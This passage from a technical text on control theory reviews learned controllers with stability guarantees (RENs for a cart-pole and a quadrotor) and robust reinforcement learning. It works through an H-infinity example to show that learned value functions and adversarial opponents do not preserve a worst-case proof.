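In a second experiment, which allowed for model error, a cart balanced a pole whose mass could be anything from 0.14 to 0.35 kilograms. Barbara and colleagues computed the H-infinity norm from the learned command to the prediction error, with a filter that allows more gain at some frequencies, and used the inverse of that norm as the REN's Lipschitz bound. This is the small-gain calculation from the lag example. The controller was stable over the whole range of masses and performed about as well as a constant-gain LQG controller that was given the mass. A popular type of recurrent network without such a bound became unstable with light poles, usually only after running for longer than the period used in training.

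Removing the filter or replacing the REN with a linear system raised the cost. Feeding the network the measurements instead of the prediction errors raised it the most, because the small-gain condition then required a much lower Lipschitz bound.

### Agile flight

*Learning Robust Agile Flight Control with Stability Guarantees* (Pries and Ryll, 2025) applies the same structure to a 0.72-kilogram quadrotor drone. A REN receives the difference between the drone's measured and predicted state, and the upcoming flight path, and adjusts a conventional controller's acceleration command. The table gives the average position error in metres over 30 simulated flights, excluding crashes, with the share of flights that crashed in brackets. The predictive controller solves an optimization problem at every step.

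| Change from the model | Conventional | Predictive | Conventional with REN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% more drag | 0.74 (7%) | 0.73 (0%) | 0.67 (0%) |
| Motors respond 30% more slowly | 0.49 (0%) | 0.42 (0%) | 0.44 (0%) |
| 30% more mass | 0.89 (7%) | 0.78 (10%) | 0.62 (0%) |
| Outside force of 15 newtons | 0.65 (7%) | 0.71 (27%) | 0.34 (3%) |

The REN helped most against the outside force, which was about twice the drone's weight. Its training included random forces of up to 20 newtons, which probably explains part of this advantage. On a real drone in strong wind, it followed a racing course more closely than the other two controllers did. It needed about 0.6 milliseconds per command, compared with 3 milliseconds for the predictive controller.

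The 3 percent in the last row is one crash in 30 flights, even though the controller had a stability proof. The proof assumes an exact model and a conventional controller that makes the loop contracting. A drone near the limits of its motors may not satisfy the second assumption. Pries and Ryll note that model errors create a feedback loop through the REN, which then needs a Lipschitz bound, but they do not calculate one for the drone. The table is therefore evidence of robustness in tests under conditions that the proof does not cover.

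### From H-infinity control to robust reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a controller, called a policy, by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The policy can depend heavily on details of the simulator it trained in. *Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2005), by Jun Morimoto and Kenji Doya, aims to reduce this dependence by using the game behind H-infinity control. One learner chooses the commands, and another chooses disturbances and is penalized in proportion to their energy. The learners estimate a value function, which is the total future loss from each state if both play well.

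The learned solution agreed with the one from H-infinity theory for a pendulum near its upright position, where the equations are almost linear. On the full task of swinging the pendulum up, the policy still worked after changes in weight and friction that made ordinary reinforcement learning fail. Later work kept the opponent but moved further from the theory. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Pinto and colleagues trained one neural network to control simulated robots and a second to push them off balance.

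H-infinity theory also supplies a proof, and learning does not preserve it. The earlier design example shows what the proof requires. The plant was dx/dt = −x + 2(w + u), the policy was u = −x, and the errors were x and u. With the value function V = x²/2,

dV/dt + x² + u² − w² = −(x − w)² ≤ 0

for every state and every disturbance, so the gain from w to the errors is at most 1. If learning returned V = 0.4x² instead, the left side would be positive at w = 0.8x, and V would prove nothing, although the policy is the same. A neural network's value function contains such errors in many places, and training checks only the states it visits.

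The opponent cannot replace the proof because, as in adversarial training, its search gives only a lower bound on the worst case. The true gain in this example is 0.94, but an opponent that had learned to push with a sine wave of frequency 3 would find an amplification of only 0.67. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) gives an overview of guarantees by method and lists none for reinforcement learning without a model of the plant, unless the designer adds one from elsewhere.

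A Lipschitz bound on the policy limits how much a sensor error can change the command. If the bound is 10, an error of size 0.01 changes the command by at most 0.1 at that instant. *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks* (2024), by Barbara, Wang and Manchester, tests such policies on a pendulum and on the video game Pong. Policies with smaller bounds withstood noise and deliberate attacks better than unconstrained ones. Policies bounded by spectral normalization played much worse even without an attack, while those built with sandwich layers became more robust with little or no loss in performance. But the policy's bound limits the effect of an error only at a single step. The changed command alters the next measurement, and without a bound on the plant's gain, the error can grow without limit.
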